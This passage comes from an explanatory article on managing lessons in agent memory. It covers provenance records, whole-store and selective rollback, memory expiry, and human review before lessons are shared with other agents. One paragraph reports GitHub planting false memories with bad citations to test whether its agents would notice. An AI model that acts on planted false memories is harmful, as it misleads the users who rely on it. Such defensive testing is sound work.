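| Lesson writer | Model and prompt version |
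| Earlier versions | None |
| Uses | Briefs of 12, 19 and 26 January, with their outcomes |
| Approval | Copper editor, 9 January, for the copper writer only |

If one version of the judge turns out to have been too lenient, the operator can use the judge field to find the lessons that need another look, and the list of uses to find the briefs that may contain errors. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends similar records, including the evidence for each memory, its previous version and the reason for any change.

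CrewAI's current memory discards the source material and doesn't record the model, prompt version or approval behind an entry, according to *CrewAI Memory*. A system that records these details can still lose them when it merges lessons, as IBM's library once did without warning. The IBM team now tests that each merge preserves them.

Lee's evidence-linked memory suggests that agents can also use a link to the source run, but a lesson that can be traced to its source may still be false. *TRACE* gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which remains traceable after someone cancels the booking.

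### Undoing a bad lesson

The simplest rollback is to restore an earlier copy of the whole store, as *ChronoMem* (2026) does. This is quick, but it also removes every good lesson learned since that copy was made. If the copper crew discovers in April that its judge changed in February, restoring the January store would erase two months of learning.

A more selective rollback removes only what the bad lesson affected. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that traces which claims, actions and later memories depended on a faulty one. It keeps those with independent support, deletes or isolates faulty memories, and reruns the affected steps. This preserves more of the store but requires recording each use of a memory as it happens. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, partly because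 few of them keep such records. Neither form of rollback can undo a payment or recall a brief that a buyer has already acted on.

GitHub instead has agents check memories and lets old ones expire. Copilot's memories expire after 28 days, according to a second announcement from GitHub (2026). When the company planted false memories with bad citations, its agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected them, although GitHub doesn't report how many cases it tried. An agent can check a claim about code against the code, but it has nothing similar for checking advice such as "state forecasts firmly".

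### Approval before sharing

A person can also review each lesson before other agents receive it, while a mistake would still affect only one agent.

The evidence that human approval helps is indirect. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills, while curated ones raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Curated skills also did far better than self-written ones in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, but the curated ones contained tested code for the calculations. Neither study measured the effect of having a person approve or reject agents' own lessons. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) also suggests that testing can replace some human approval. It reports that skills revised by comparing paired runs, without outside verdicts, had a success rate 17.2 points above that of the curated skills.

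If a pipeline produces 20 new lessons a day and each takes five minutes to review, someone spends an hour and 40 minutes a day approving them. Useful lessons also wait in a queue, and a tired reviewer may start to approve everything. The operator can reduce the load by sending people only the lessons that have passed a replay test and are proposed for sharing. The reviewer should see the source run and the test results beside each lesson.
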